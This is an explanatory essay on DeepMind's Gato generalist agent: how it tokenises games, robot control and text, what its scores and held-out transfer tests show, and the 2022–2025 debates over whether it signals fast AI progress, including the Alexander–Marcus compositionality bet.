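# Generalist AI agents and what they show about the pace of AI progress

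## What a generalist agent is and how Gato worked

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives an observation, such as a camera image or a line of text, chooses an action, and then receives a new observation that partly depends on that action. A generalist agent is a single trained system that acts in many different kinds of tasks using one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A specialist is a system trained or engineered for one task or one family of tasks. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, is an example of a specialist.

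DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023) presented Gato, the best-known early generalist, on 12 May 2022. According to the research paper, *A Generalist Agent* (2022), the same network with the same weights could play Atari video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on agents that control a real or simulated body, called Gato "the first big attempt" at a unified model for such agents. The paper also set off a public argument about the speed of AI progress. *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, an explainer for non-technical readers from soon after the release, opens with that argument. People still disagree about whether breadth like Gato's is any evidence of how fast AI is progressing.

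Transfer is the change in performance on one task that comes from training on others. A network trained on one maze game may do better in a second maze (positive transfer), no better (zero) or worse (negative). Distillation is training one network to imitate the outputs of other, already trained systems. In a side experiment with Gato's architecture, DeepMind trained a separate expert on each of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks and distilled the experts' recorded behaviour into one small network. Fine-tuning is training an already trained network further on a small set of examples of a new task. Google DeepMind's *RoboCat* (2023) describes a robot agent that can learn a new task from as few as 100 demonstrations. A held-out task is one that developers keep out of training to test the system on something new, as DeepMind did with the Atari game Boxing when training Gato.

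Researchers define "generalist" differently. *OmniActor* (2025) applies the word to models that handle both screen interfaces and robot manipulation. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses a stricter definition that requires the agent to adapt its behaviour to new situations. Gato clearly meets the basic definition of a generalist, which is a model that uses one set of weights for many tasks. Whether it meets Zhu's depends on how well it performed on held-out tasks.

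### One stream of tokens

Gato is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind large language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens (small units of data, such as pieces of words) and predicts which token comes next. The tokens don't have to represent text, so DeepMind converted every kind of data Gato was trained on into tokens and arranged them in sequence.

For text, a standard tool splits the words into pieces and gives each piece an integer between 0 and 31,999. A button press on a game controller is already an integer, between 0 and 1,023, so it needs no conversion. Joint torques, the turning forces that motors apply at a robot's joints, vary continuously, so the software compresses each value into the range from −1 to 1, assigns it to one of 1,024 equal bins, and records the bin as an integer from 32,000 upwards. It converts readings from the robot's joint sensors the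 same way. The ranges for word pieces and buttons overlap, so the number 7 can represent a piece of text in one sequence and a joystick direction in another, and only the surrounding tokens distinguish the two.

The software cuts each image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order, and a small image network converts each square directly into a vector, a list of numbers. All other tokens get their vectors from a lookup table, and the transformer then processes all the vectors in the same way. For each moment of a game, the observation comes first, then a separator, then the action. The moments are joined in order, so a whole episode (one run of the task from start to finish) forms a single long sequence.

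The transformer has 1.18 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, usually rounded to 1.2 billion. Its context window, the most input it can process at once, is 1,024 tokens. DeepMind chose the model's size so that it could run fast enough to control a real robot arm in real time.

### What the network learned to predict

At each position in a training sequence, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, which is the number that training drives down, is

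L(θ) = − Σ m(b, l) · log p( s(b, l) | s(b, 1), …, s(b, l − 1); θ )

θ stands for the weights, s(b, l) for the token at position l of sequence b, and p for the probability the network gives that token, given the earlier tokens in the sequence. The sum runs over every position of every sequence in a training batch. The mask m(b, l) is 1 if the token is text or an action by the recorded agent, and 0 for anything else, such as an image patch or a sensor reading.

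To calculate the loss, the training process takes the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to each correct word piece and each correct action, adds the logarithms up and flips the sign. A probability of 0.8 on the correct token adds about 0.22 to the loss, and a probability of 0.05 adds about 3. Observations affect the predictions because they are in the context, but failing to predict the next screen adds nothing to the loss. The loss also has no term for points scored or games won. Gato learned by imitation, and a lower loss means a closer match to what the recorded agent did next.

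When Gato plays an Atari game, its input sequence starts with a prompt to identify the task, because many tasks share the same kind of screen and the same buttons, and DeepMind supplied no label to tell them apart. The prompt is a stretch of tokens from a successful episode of the same game. A quarter of the training sequences included a prompt from the same task. The game then sends its first screen. At 80 by 64 pixels, an example size used in the paper, the screen is divided into a grid of 5 by 4 patches. The resulting 20 vectors are added to the sequence, followed by a separator. The transformer outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one, such as the integer for "fire", decodes it and sends it to the game. The game advances one step and returns a new screen, and the process repeats.

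At that screen size, one step takes 22 tokens, so the context window holds about 46 steps. Of those 22 tokens, only the button press would have counted in the training loss. A robot arm needs several numbers for a single movement. Google DeepMind's *A Generalist Agent* (2022), the announcement that accompanied the paper, explains that Gato samples these numbers one token at a time, and that the action goes to the environment only once it is complete.

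### Where the data came from

DeepMind counted 604 tasks in Gato's training data: 596 control tasks and eight datasets of text and images. The control tasks supplied about 85% of the training samples. People had produced the text and images, largely on the web. Most of the control data came from specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. For Atari, DeepMind trained a separate agent on each game for 200 million steps and recorded episodes during training. Because an agent plays many bad games while it is learning, the team kept only episodes that scored at least 80% of the agent's best sustained average. In BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, the demonstrations came from a scripted bot instead of a trained agent, and the bot had access to information that an ordinary player would not have.

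How impressive Gato's 604 tasks are depends on what counts as a separate task. DeepMind Lab, a family of first-person 3D environments, accounts for 254 of them, or 42%. A single agent, which DeepMind had trained jointly on 18 of the levels, generated the recordings for the entire family. The family's other levels are hand-made, and each has a map that hardly changes between episodes apart from details such as wall colour and lighting. Elsewhere in the list, many of the simulated bodies appear twice, once with numerical sensor readings and once with camera images. Counting by family of environments gives roughly a dozen kinds of control task, which is still very broad for one network in 2022.

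### Half of the expert's score

The team ran Gato 50 times on each simulated control task and averaged the scores. They then converted each average to a scale where 0% is the score of random play and 100% is the score of the expert behind that task's training data. For example, if random play earns 200 points in a game and the expert earns 1,200, a score of 700 points is 50%. Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks. The paper reports this count out of 604 tasks, but that total includes eight text and image datasets that have no expert score.

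Gato's percentage scores compare its performance with an expert's on the same task. A score of 50% means that Gato succeeded in half of its attempts only if the task rewards nothing but success. It also doesn't mean that Gato was half as good as a person, because the experts in many Atari games are far better than people. On the 51 standard Atari games, Gato averaged only 30.9% of the expert's score but matched or beat the average human score in 23 of them. Points can also be harder to earn in some parts of the scale than in others. The last tenth of the scale may take more skill than the first half in one game and very little in another, so two scores of 50% may not reflect equally good play.

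The most important limit is that these tasks were all in the training set. The score measures how much recorded skill one network could hold and reproduce, but not how well it would handle a new game. DeepMind tested performance on held-out tasks separately, with fine-tuning.

The average also varies widely between families. In DeepMind Lab it was 91.4%, three times the Atari figure, and that family makes up two fifths of the list, so it strongly affects the headline count. *DeepMind’s generalist AI, Gato* notes that Gato matched its experts on nearly 200 tasks, most of them in 3D simulated control. The Gato paper itself describes the agent's dialogue and captioning as rudimentary.

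DeepMind also compared three sizes of the network, with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. The team averaged the percentage scores within each family and then across families, so that DeepMind Lab would not dominate the result. After the same amount of training data, the larger networks did clearly better. Three sizes spanning a factor of fifteen are enough to show that performance improves with size, but rather few for predicting how a network a hundred times larger would perform. DeepMind certainly had room to train a larger one. *DeepMind’s generalist AI, Gato* cites an estimate by Lennart Heim, who researches the computing power behind AI, that training Gato would cost about $50,000 on Google's cloud, compared with more than $11 million for PaLM, Google's large language model of the same year.

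### Breadth, level and rate

The fact that one network does 604 tasks doesn't by itself show that AI is improving quickly, because breadth, level and rate are separate quantities. Breadth is how many different kinds of task a system covers, level is how well it does them, and rate is how fast breadth or level changes over time.

Zhu defines a policy as a rule that takes the agent's history of observations and actions, together with the task, and gives a probability for each action. The goal is a single policy that earns the highest possible expected reward, averaged over a range of environments and tasks. This formula helps separate breadth, which depends on the environments and tasks included in the average, from level, which is the reward the policy earns. It counts steps within an episode but does not include calendar time.

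An agent's breadth (how many kinds of task it can do) and its level (how well it does them) can change independently. A team can increase breadth by adding another dataset to the training mix, without any new method and without improving performance on the existing tasks. A laboratory that trains a better Go program raises the level without adding breadth. Gato was unusually broad for its time, and it performed well in some families of tasks and poorly in others.

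Measuring the rate of AI progress requires at least two results from different dates on the same measure. Gato is one system at one date, so it doesn't directly show a rate. The size comparison shows performance rising with parameter count, not over time, since all three networks belong to the same project. Using it to forecast progress would also require knowing how quickly laboratories will enlarge such networks and whether performance keeps rising beyond the sizes tested, neither of which the experiment shows.

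Gato can indirectly inform a view about the pace of AI progress. Someone who had expected a system like it in 2027 and saw it in 2022 has a reason to expect faster progress. How strong that reason is depends as much on what they had expected, and why, as on Gato itself.

### From Gato to language-model agents

DeepMind built Gato for research, and the paper states that it is not intended for commercial or production use. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview *Demis Hassabis*, published on 1 July 2022, DeepMind's chief executive said that the company was in the middle of scaling Gato up, according to the automatic transcript that gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, posted online. A forum post, *What will the scaled up GATO look like?*, took this to mean a release by the end of the year or early in the next, possibly with several hundred billion parameters. No such release appears to have followed.

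Later research did build on Gato's architecture. In June 2023 Google DeepMind combined it with a large set of recordings from robot arms to make RoboCat. RoboCat is narrower than Gato because it only controls arms, but it works with several different kinds of them. Outside the company, Gallouédec, Beeching and colleagues (2024) built a similar model in *Jack of All Trades, Master of Some, a Multi-Purpose Transformer Agent*. It also uses a single set of weights for games, control, vision and text, and they released the model and its training data openly.

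Most later work built on models that others had already trained on text and images, because training a general policy from scratch takes a great deal of computation. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) identifies this as the bottleneck in Gato's approach, though it still names Gato as the policy trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent made by fine-tuning a language model that also accepts images on demonstrations from robot manipulation, navigation, video games and screen control. Imitation alone produced a capable agent that rarely recovered from its own mistakes, so the researchers added a stage that Gato's training did not include, reinforcement learning, in which the agent practises and learns from the consequences of its errors.

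Google DeepMind's later work on game worlds took the same direction. On 13 November 2025, the company announced SIMA 2, an agent that can navigate 3D worlds it has never encountered before (SiliconANGLE, *Google DeepMind’s SIMA 2 agent learns to think and act*, 2025). SIMA 2 is also a research system, and is built on Gemini, the company's general language model. According to InfoQ (2025), the company gave early access to a small group of academics and game developers, and acknowledged that the agent still has trouble with very long tasks that need many steps of reasoning.

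The general systems of 2026 are mostly language models with tools. Zhu describes their training as next-token prediction on internet-scale text, followed by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and credits them with broad abilities in reasoning, tool use and interactive problem-solving. Software around the model, called a harness, gives it a task and a record of earlier steps. The model writes a command, such as one to run a program or open a web page, and the harness carries it out and adds the result to that record. Gato worked in the same kind of loop, receiving a screen image and responding with a button press.

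Language-model agents get their breadth differently from Gato, though. To add a game to Gato, DeepMind first needed an expert at that game and recordings of its play. A language-model agent can often use a new tool after reading a description of it, because the text connects the tool to much of what the model learned in training. Adding tasks therefore takes the developers of a 2026 system far less effort than it took DeepMind in 2022, so the number of tasks a system covers is weaker evidence of how much work or insight went into it.

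## Three readings of Gato: a landmark, a repackaging, or what was already expected

Within days of Gato's release, readers of the paper disagreed about what DeepMind's results showed, though they rarely disputed the results themselves. Some saw an early form of general AI, while others saw a few hundred existing agents combined into one file. Several people on both sides said they had expected something like it.

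### The case for a landmark

Nando de Freitas, a senior author of *A Generalist Agent*, made the boldest claim. A columnist at the technology news site The Next Web had written that nothing in the paper pointed towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable and wide-ranging as a person. De Freitas replied on Twitter on 14 May 2022, two days after the paper's release: "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He wrote that models still had to become bigger, safer, faster and more efficient, with smarter memory, more kinds of input and "innovative data", and that solving those problems would deliver AGI. He saw no need for philosophy about symbols, the explicit logical notation that some researchers consider essential to reasoning, because he thought large networks could create and manipulate symbols without help.

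The slogan oversimplifies De Freitas's claim. He argued that researchers already had the basic recipe for AGI and only needed to improve it. Those improvements included research problems such as memory and data, and he named one line of work on memory as necessary. He didn't say that Gato was AGI, or that extra parameters alone would produce it. De Freitas has since left DeepMind, and Microsoft AI's company profile *Nando de Freitas* (2025) lists him as a vice president.

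In a forum discussion of *A Generalist Agent*, the Gato paper, a reader wondered whether it would be fair to call Gato AGI, though not yet superintelligent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, said yes and described it as "Sub-human-level AGI."

The argument for calling Gato a landmark starts with the fact that a transformer can train on any task whose observations and actions can be written as a sequence of tokens, so nobody has to design a new network for each task. One participant in the forum discussion concluded that anyone with specialist models for hundreds or thousands of tasks could now combine them in a single model fairly easily. This was less obvious in 2022 than it may sound, because a few years earlier, a network trained on several Atari games at once tended to get worse at them. Researchers counted it as a success when careful engineering produced one network that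 played the whole set with mediocre scores. DeepMind trained Gato on Atari, robot arms, photographs and web text together, and needed hardly any special techniques to keep the tasks from interfering with one another.

Larger networks performed better in DeepMind's size comparison. The team stopped at 1.18 billion parameters so that Gato could control a robot arm in real time, not because performance had stopped improving with size.

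Gato was also cheap to train. In the forum discussion, the $50,000 estimate is based on 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for four days, or about 24,600 chip-hours, at $2 each. PaLM used 8.4 million chip-hours on a newer chip. By the same estimate, a laboratory with PaLM's budget could train a Gato 106 times bigger, with about 125 billion parameters.

Both figures make the recipe look somewhat better than it is. The $50,000 covers only the final network, not the specialists it imitated. The factor of 106 depends on DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling laws, under which a model's size and its training data should grow together, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. A network of 125 billion parameters would then need about 2.5 trillion tokens. Gato trained on about 500 billion, most of them from recordings of specialists at work. One participant in the wider online debate gave a 95% chance that nobody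 would build a Gato a hundred times larger, because the demonstrations would be too hard to produce and developers would have to find another source of data. That was a good prediction, as most developers of later agents started from language models instead.

None of this shows that progress will be fast. If every new task costs as much as the one before it, a laboratory that doubles its budget only doubles its number of tasks, and the recipe's only advantage is simplicity. To infer fast progress, one must also assume that transfer will appear with scale, so that learning some tasks makes the next one cheaper. Suppose, for example, that the first task costs c and the nth task costs c/√n. The first n tasks together then cost about 2c√n, so doubling the budget quadruples the number of tasks.

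Kokotajlo expected transfer, but he said he would have been a bit surprised to find much of it in a network as small as Gato, trained on so few tasks. Transfer is the premise that matters most for the pace of AI progress, but in 2022 it was a forecast about larger systems, and DeepMind's own transfer tests on Gato gave it only limited support.

### The case for repackaging

The Next Web's columnist compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 different games, rather than one game that people can play in 600 ways. A machine-learning researcher made a more careful version of this argument in an online exchange with Kokotajlo. The researcher argued that Gato clearly distilled a large number of trained agents into one fairly small set of weights, but did nothing else. On this view, a cloud storage bucket holding all the original agents, with a short script to choose which one to run, would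 be just as much of a generalist. Giving Gato a prompt from an Atari game would be like picking a file from the bucket.

DeepMind had to train the specialists before it could train Gato. Anyone in that position who wants an agent for a new task could take the closest specialist and fine-tune it instead. The specialist is usually much smaller than Gato, so each training step takes less compute, and there is no need to train Gato first. If this works about as well as fine-tuning Gato, the generalist is an unnecessary step. The researcher thought it did for the robot-stacking task and wasn't sure about others, but argued that DeepMind should have used this approach as the baseline.

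One reply is that developers don't always have a set of specialist agents. The photographs and web text in Gato's data, for example, didn't come from any. People could also fly drones around a warehouse for a few days, and a network could learn from the recordings. Demonstrations might come from a search program that is too slow to use in practice, an agent whose owner won't share it, or the few lucky successes among thousands of random attempts. One example in Gato's training data is the BabyAI bot, which uses privileged information. The bot is useless without that information, but a network that imitates it can learn to act on the ordinary view alone.

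The critic accepted that Gato had other data but pointed out that the excitement was about the control tasks, where most of the demonstrations did come from trained agents. That seems a fair description of Gato, but it is a much weaker objection to the recipe in general, which only requires recordings of good behaviour from any source.

Kokotajlo instead replied that a folder of models plus a rule for choosing among them can only do what at least one of the models can already do. A single network is better than the folder if it can handle a new task with few or no examples, or if it gains from transfer. The critic answered that developers can get transfer without a Gato, by fine-tuning one specialist or training a network on a handful of closely related tasks. Gato is at the far end of this range, since DeepMind trained it on a very wide mix of tasks, including some that nobody would expect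 to help each other. The critic thought the best mix was somewhere in the middle.

By this point, as Kokotajlo remarked, they were answering different questions. The critic was asking as a practitioner whether there would ever be a reason to use Gato instead of existing methods, and by that standard a system that only equals its specialists is a failure. Kokotajlo was forecasting what would happen to single networks like this one as they grew, so it hardly mattered whether the first small one was useful. Someone could consistently see no reason ever to use Gato and still expect its successors to be powerful. They really disagreed about how much transfer between distant tasks would come with scale, and no network of Gato's size could settle that.

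A related complaint, made in *DeepMind's generalist AI, Gato*, is that scaling alone would not take Gato past its experts on a wide range of tasks, because training rewards it for copying them and not for exploring. This tends to be true, but if several recorded players make different mistakes, a network that learns their most common choice in each situation can play better than any of them. DeepMind also dropped the weaker Atari episodes, so Gato learned from better play than an expert's average over that expert's own training.

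Participants in the forum discussion also disagreed about whether Gato could plan. One argued that it couldn't take an unfamiliar task, simulate the results of different actions and choose the best, as an agent called Dreamer does with a learned model of its environment. Another objected that stacking blocks and playing Atari must take some planning. But Gato had trained on recordings of both, so it could have succeeded by imitating agents that may have planned, without planning itself. Its short context also limited it, because during an episode the network could adapt only to what was still in that context.

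The sceptic did expect a scaled-up Gato to keep improving steadily and predictably, but objected that developers would have to scale up the demonstrations too, and that the demonstrations would then contain most of the intelligence. For anyone interested in the pace of progress, this is a stronger objection than the one about the storage bucket, because a method that needs a demonstration of everything can advance only as fast as people and other programs can supply demonstrations.

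### Sourbut's switching hypothesis

In *Gato's Generalisation*, Oliver Sourbut (2022) tried to explain what might be happening inside the network. He was playing devil's advocate. He expected major advances in general agents in that decade or the next, but didn't think Gato was progress towards them. Its ingredients were old. Imitation of expert behaviour dates from about the early 1990s, and the attention mechanism central to transformers dates from the early 2010s.

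He compared Gato with DQN, DeepMind's first system for learning Atari games from the screen, which dates from 2013. DQN used a separate network for each game and learned without demonstrations. The original networks had fewer than a million parameters, and those in a later version had slightly over a million, about a thousandth of Gato's 1.18 billion. At the later size, separate networks for all 51 standard games would have around 60 million parameters in total, or 5% of Gato's. The later version also used a quarter of the game experience that DeepMind gave each of Gato's Atari experts, and it looked at only the four most recent frames. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Gato uses its parameters for much more than Atari, and DQN played less well than the newer experts. But it does undercut the idea that Gato was a tiny network with surprising abilities, because Gato was very large compared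 with the networks normally used for these games, even though it was tiny compared with PaLM.

Sourbut guesses that training first gives the network good internal representations of each type of input, and that the early layers then detect which family of tasks a sequence belongs to. This should be easy, because a 20-patch screen followed by a button press looks nothing like a paragraph of text or a list of joint angles. The network would then tag the sequence internally and send it along a route learned more or less separately for that family, before predicting the next token in the usual way. If this is right, the network contains both the storage bucket and its script, although in a messier form. Sourbut called the separate routes the most speculative part.

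On this account, related tasks help each other because they share features, such as ways of recognising objects in an image. Unrelated training might help a little by moving the weights out of their random starting state into a region where learning goes faster, which he called "burn in". He didn't expect any benefit to come from a general ability to plan or pursue goals, and he had the impression that most of the paper's authors would agree.

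Sourbut proposed several tests. A researcher could train a very simple classifier on the activity in each layer and see how early in the network it can identify the task. They could also remove all images from training to find out whether image features explain the benefits DeepMind saw. Sourbut also wanted more than four held-out tasks, including some really unlike the training data, and said that success on those would substantially change his mind.

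Even if the classifier test found the task's identity in an early layer, that wouldn't show that the games use separate routes, because any network that plays both Pong and Breakout has to work out which game it's in. A more direct test would disable the units that matter most for one game and check whether performance on other tasks suffers. If only that game suffered, the result would support Sourbut, while wider damage would suggest that the tasks share more than he supposed.

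The storage-bucket comparison is harder to apply to the language-model agents of 2026, because there was no set of specialist systems from which developers could have copied all the agents' abilities. The same suspicion now appears as the charge that the models have memorised the tests.

### Errors that a person would not make

Cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2022), in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, replied to de Freitas on different grounds. He granted that Gato did things across text, images and control that no earlier system had done, but he was bothered by its "moments of brilliance coupled with absolute discomprehension". In one sample conversation in the Gato paper, for example, the model gives Marseille as the capital of France.

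Marcus argues that these systems make different kinds of mistakes from people. A competent adult may be wrong about many things but doesn't lose track of which object is on top of which in the middle of a sensible answer. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, could draw a convincing astronaut on a horse but failed at a red cube on top of a blue cube. Marcus points out that researchers had been documenting failures of this type in neural networks since 1988, and that they persisted as parameter counts grew from millions to trillions. He concluded that something was missing, and that AI needed ideas from the study of human thought, including explicit symbols, to supply it.

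Murray Shanahan, a researcher at DeepMind, was also unconvinced by de Freitas. Marcus quotes him as seeing "very little in Gato" to suggest that scaling alone would lead to human-level generalisation. Shanahan's remark is narrower than Marcus's argument because it concerns only what Gato is evidence for. Someone who believed in scaling for other reasons could accept it.

Gato's bad conversation is poor evidence either way. As a participant in the forum discussion worked out, only about a tenth of its training was on plain text, and it was smaller than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which also made elementary mistakes. The blogger Scott Alexander answered Marcus with an argument about scale, though he was discussing the GPT models and not Gato. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. Alexander put the human brain at 100 trillion, a number he himself called irresponsible.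 If GPT-3, at a thousandth of that size, reasons badly but clearly better than GPT-2, its mistakes don't show that the approach has a ceiling.

Alexander also doubted that strange errors are evidence that a model lacks some necessary part. He gave a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had used on GPT-3, and the child got 73% right, compared with GPT-3's 63%. A five-year-old has the same kind of brain as an adult but uses it less well. Alexander thinks people build their models of the world out of pattern-matching, which gets deeper with more brainpower, and that a neural network might do the same. One child's answers to one set of questions can't establish this, but they do show that a mind with all the necessary parts can still score badly on such a test.

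Alexander gave his theory close to a 50–50 chance of being right. He gave a 66% chance that, before 2030, a language model would make few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps beating a ten-year-old. He gave a 90% chance that the first widely accepted AGI would descend from the kind of deep learning behind GPT-3, but only a 40% chance that it would arrive without another major change in method. He was therefore much less confident than de Freitas that existing methods were enough, although both were arguing against Marcus.

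### A bet on five pictures

Alexander made his bet with a commenter called Vitor, not with Marcus, as people often say. Vitor thought that image generators failed because they had no internal model of the world. The bet was about compositionality, the ability to build or understand a whole from its parts and the relations between them. According to Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), the two agreed on five prompts in June 2022. One asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven with a key in its beak sits on a woman's shoulder. The best image model of June 2025 would get ten attempts at each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for three of the five prompts, at least one picture was right in every detail.

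| Date | Model | Prompts satisfied | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Best available | 0 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 1 of 5 | Data-labelling company Surge |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Google Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with gwern's agreement |

Alexander won comfortably and was right that better models would overcome the weakness, but it took longer than he had expected. In 2022 he had written that problems like these should go away with a few months of research, and that September he declared victory based on the Imagen pictures, which Surge's staff then rejected. Other forecasters were also too optimistic. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) shows a community forecast of 90% from 85 forecasters, and the question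 resolved as "No".

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but denied that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. He argued that the five prompts had been public for three years and could have entered the training data, and that a company can always patch a known failure. He asked the same model to draw five figures on a stage, including a one-armed person, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed all four times. In one picture, the person had both arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had a wheel.

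But memorised prompts can't be the whole explanation. Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which DALL-E 2 would probably have got wrong. Alexander admits that the model failed when he asked for a fox with a newspaper, a basketball, lipstick and a raven. So they largely agree that performance had improved a great deal but still broke down when a prompt contained enough unusual details. Alexander compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, and expects better planning to fix it, while Marcus considers it a limit inherent in language models.

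Marcus predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. That could be true even if the models keep improving quickly, because a determined person can nearly always find some prompt that an imperfect system gets wrong. Five fixed prompts could instead overstate progress, since developers can train for them. A better test would draw new prompts each year by a rule set in advance, give the same prompts to people with drawing software, and track the gap between their results and the models'.

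In *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, an essay from just after the NeurIPS machine-learning conference at the end of 2025, Marcus restated his view that larger models trained on more data would not become reliable enough to amount to AGI. They would still struggle with facts, reasoning, unusual cases and generalisation. He argued that researchers should turn to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, and to models of the world and of cause and effect. As evidence that the field was coming to agree with him, he cited doubts that leading researchers had expressed at the conference and studies in which most companies saw little return from generative AI.

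Company returns are weak evidence about what the models can do, because they also depend on how well companies use the models. AI could also progress quickly whether Marcus or Alexander is right. Marcus argues that scale alone won't be enough, and the developers of the leading systems of 2026 have added reinforcement learning, tools and harnesses. If these systems improve quickly, Marcus can say that it took more than scaling, and Alexander can say that the core is still deep learning.

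### Already expected

Some of Gato's critics and some of its worried readers agreed that it was unsurprising. One reaction among machine-learning researchers was that the paper was three years overdue. Sourbut wrote that nothing in it particularly surprised him. Kokotajlo, who had just called Gato a form of AGI, said it was about what he would have expected from past progress. He thought people were right to be alarmed about AGI but should have been alarmed already, and that an exciting title and abstract had got their attention. He compared them to people who began to worry about COVID only when the hospitals filled up.

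It may seem odd to believe that AI is advancing dangerously fast and to learn nothing from a system like this. The explanation is that evidence should change a belief only to the extent that it is more probable under one hypothesis than under its rival. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and the rule for using it is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

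Two hypothetical readers in May 2022 are weighing whether AI progress is fast or slow. Both think there was a 90% chance of seeing something like Gato by then if progress is fast. The first reader knows the field and thinks the chance was 80% even if progress is slow, because all the components already existed. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, so Gato raises a starting belief of 70% in fast progress to 72%. The second reader had assumed that slow progress would mean no such system for years, and puts the chance under slow progress at 20%. The likelihood ratio is 4.5, so Gato raises a starting belief of 30% to 66%. The first reader's belief changes much less, but this reader is still the more confident of the two that progress is fast.

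There was a decent reason to agree with the first reader. A DeepMind safety researcher pointed out that a network of Gato's size could use a separate tenth of its parameters for each kind of task. Each tenth would have more than 100 million parameters, which is plenty for these games and robot arms. A single network could therefore have done well on all of them without sharing anything between tasks, and researchers could have expected this even if they thought general intelligence was far away.

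On the other hand, everyone who called Gato unsurprising in these exchanges did so after seeing it, and results tend to look more obvious afterwards. Earlier systems had trouble learning several Atari games at once, which suggests that experts should have been somewhat unsure. Some of them did change their minds a little. One commenter had doubted that existing methods could handle so many kinds of data together, and now thought that one of the last barriers to simply scaling up was gone. Even if Gato is unsurprising given the hypothesis that larger networks keep getting better, a reader can still become more confident in that hypothesis because its prediction came true.

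The Next Web's columnist drew the opposite lesson about speed from systems like Gato, DALL-E and GPT-3. He feared that AGI was decades or even centuries away, and saw these systems as impressive tricks with no understanding behind them. But Gato would be evidence of slow progress only if it were worse than what people had expected by 2022, and hardly anyone on any side of the argument said it was.

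## Does training on many tasks help with other tasks?

The case for fast progress from generalists assumes that training on old tasks makes new ones cheaper to learn. Researchers test this by training two systems, giving both the same target task and subtracting one score from the other:

transfer = score after broad training − score of the baseline

The answer depends heavily on the baseline. One common baseline is a network that starts with random weights and trains only on the target task. Another first trains on other tasks in the target's family, such as other Atari games. A third, stricter baseline first trains on the single existing task most similar to the target.

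Suppose four neural networks are each trained on the same 100 demonstrations of a robot arm hanging up a mug. The arm succeeds 5% of the time with a network that started from random weights, 50% with one first trained on the closest task, 62% with one first trained on all robot-arm tasks, and 60% with one first trained on robot arms, games and text. Depending on which of the first three networks is the baseline, the broadest training changes the success rate by +55, +10 or −2 percentage points.

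A comparison with random weights shows whether the network learned anything reusable, but hardly anyone doubts that practice at stacking red blocks helps with stacking blue ones. The comparison with same-family training is more important for judging the pace of AI progress because it tests whether training on a wider variety of tasks adds a further benefit, as is claimed for generalists.

How useful pretraining looks also depends on the amount of data for the target task. With thousands of demonstrations, the baseline can learn the task without pretraining, so the same pretraining looks much less useful than it would with ten demonstrations.

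### Gato's four held-out tasks

DeepMind kept four tasks out of Gato's training data, each from a different family. They were cartpole swing-up, in which a cart moves back and forth to swing a hanging pole upright; assembly, a task for a simulated robot arm; a DeepMind Lab task in which the agent has to collect green apples before gold ones; and the Atari game Boxing.

Gato's context window was too short to fit a useful demonstration of a new task in the prompt, so the team fine-tuned the network on each task instead. They compared models pretrained on all of Gato's data, only on data from the same family of tasks, and only on text and images, as well as a model with no pretraining. Each mix of data required a new training run, so they used the 364-million-parameter version of Gato to save computation.

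For each task, the team took the expert's 2,000 best episodes and drew 1,000 of them at random. From these they drew smaller sets of 100, 10, 5, 3 and 1, and they repeated the whole procedure three times. Each network then trained for 10,000 steps on each set. The results in *A Generalist Agent* differ from task to task:

| Held-out task | All data compared with the same family only | Text and images only, compared with no pretraining |
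|---|---|---|
| Cartpole swing-up | Better | No benefit |
| Assembly | Slightly better | Worse |
| Apples in DeepMind Lab | No visible difference | Better |
| Atari Boxing | No benefit from either | No benefit |

In DeepMind Lab, pretraining on the same family of tasks already brought the network close to the maximum reward of 19, so other data could not help much. In Boxing, the network that started with random weights seemed to do better than all the pretrained ones. DeepMind says this is because the game looks very different from the rest of the data. The paper also cites earlier research that found transfer between Atari games difficult because the games differ greatly in appearance, controls and strategy.

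In *Gato's Generalisation*, Sourbut concluded that fine-tuning is fast after closely related pretraining, slow without it, and slower still after distracting, unrelated pretraining. This fits the Boxing results well but omits the full mix's small advantage on cartpole and assembly. He also suggested that unrelated data helps mainly through image features. That could explain the result on the apple task, since DeepMind Lab's scenes look fairly natural, but not the result on cartpole, where the network received sensor readings and pretraining on text and images didn't help.

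The extra benefit on cartpole therefore probably came from other control tasks, though these may not have been very different from the tasks in cartpole's own family. Gato's training list has separate entries for versions of the same simulated bodies with slightly altered physics, such as stiffer joints or heavier limbs. If DeepMind counted those versions as outside cartpole's family, the full mix beat same-family pretraining partly because it included near-copies of that family.

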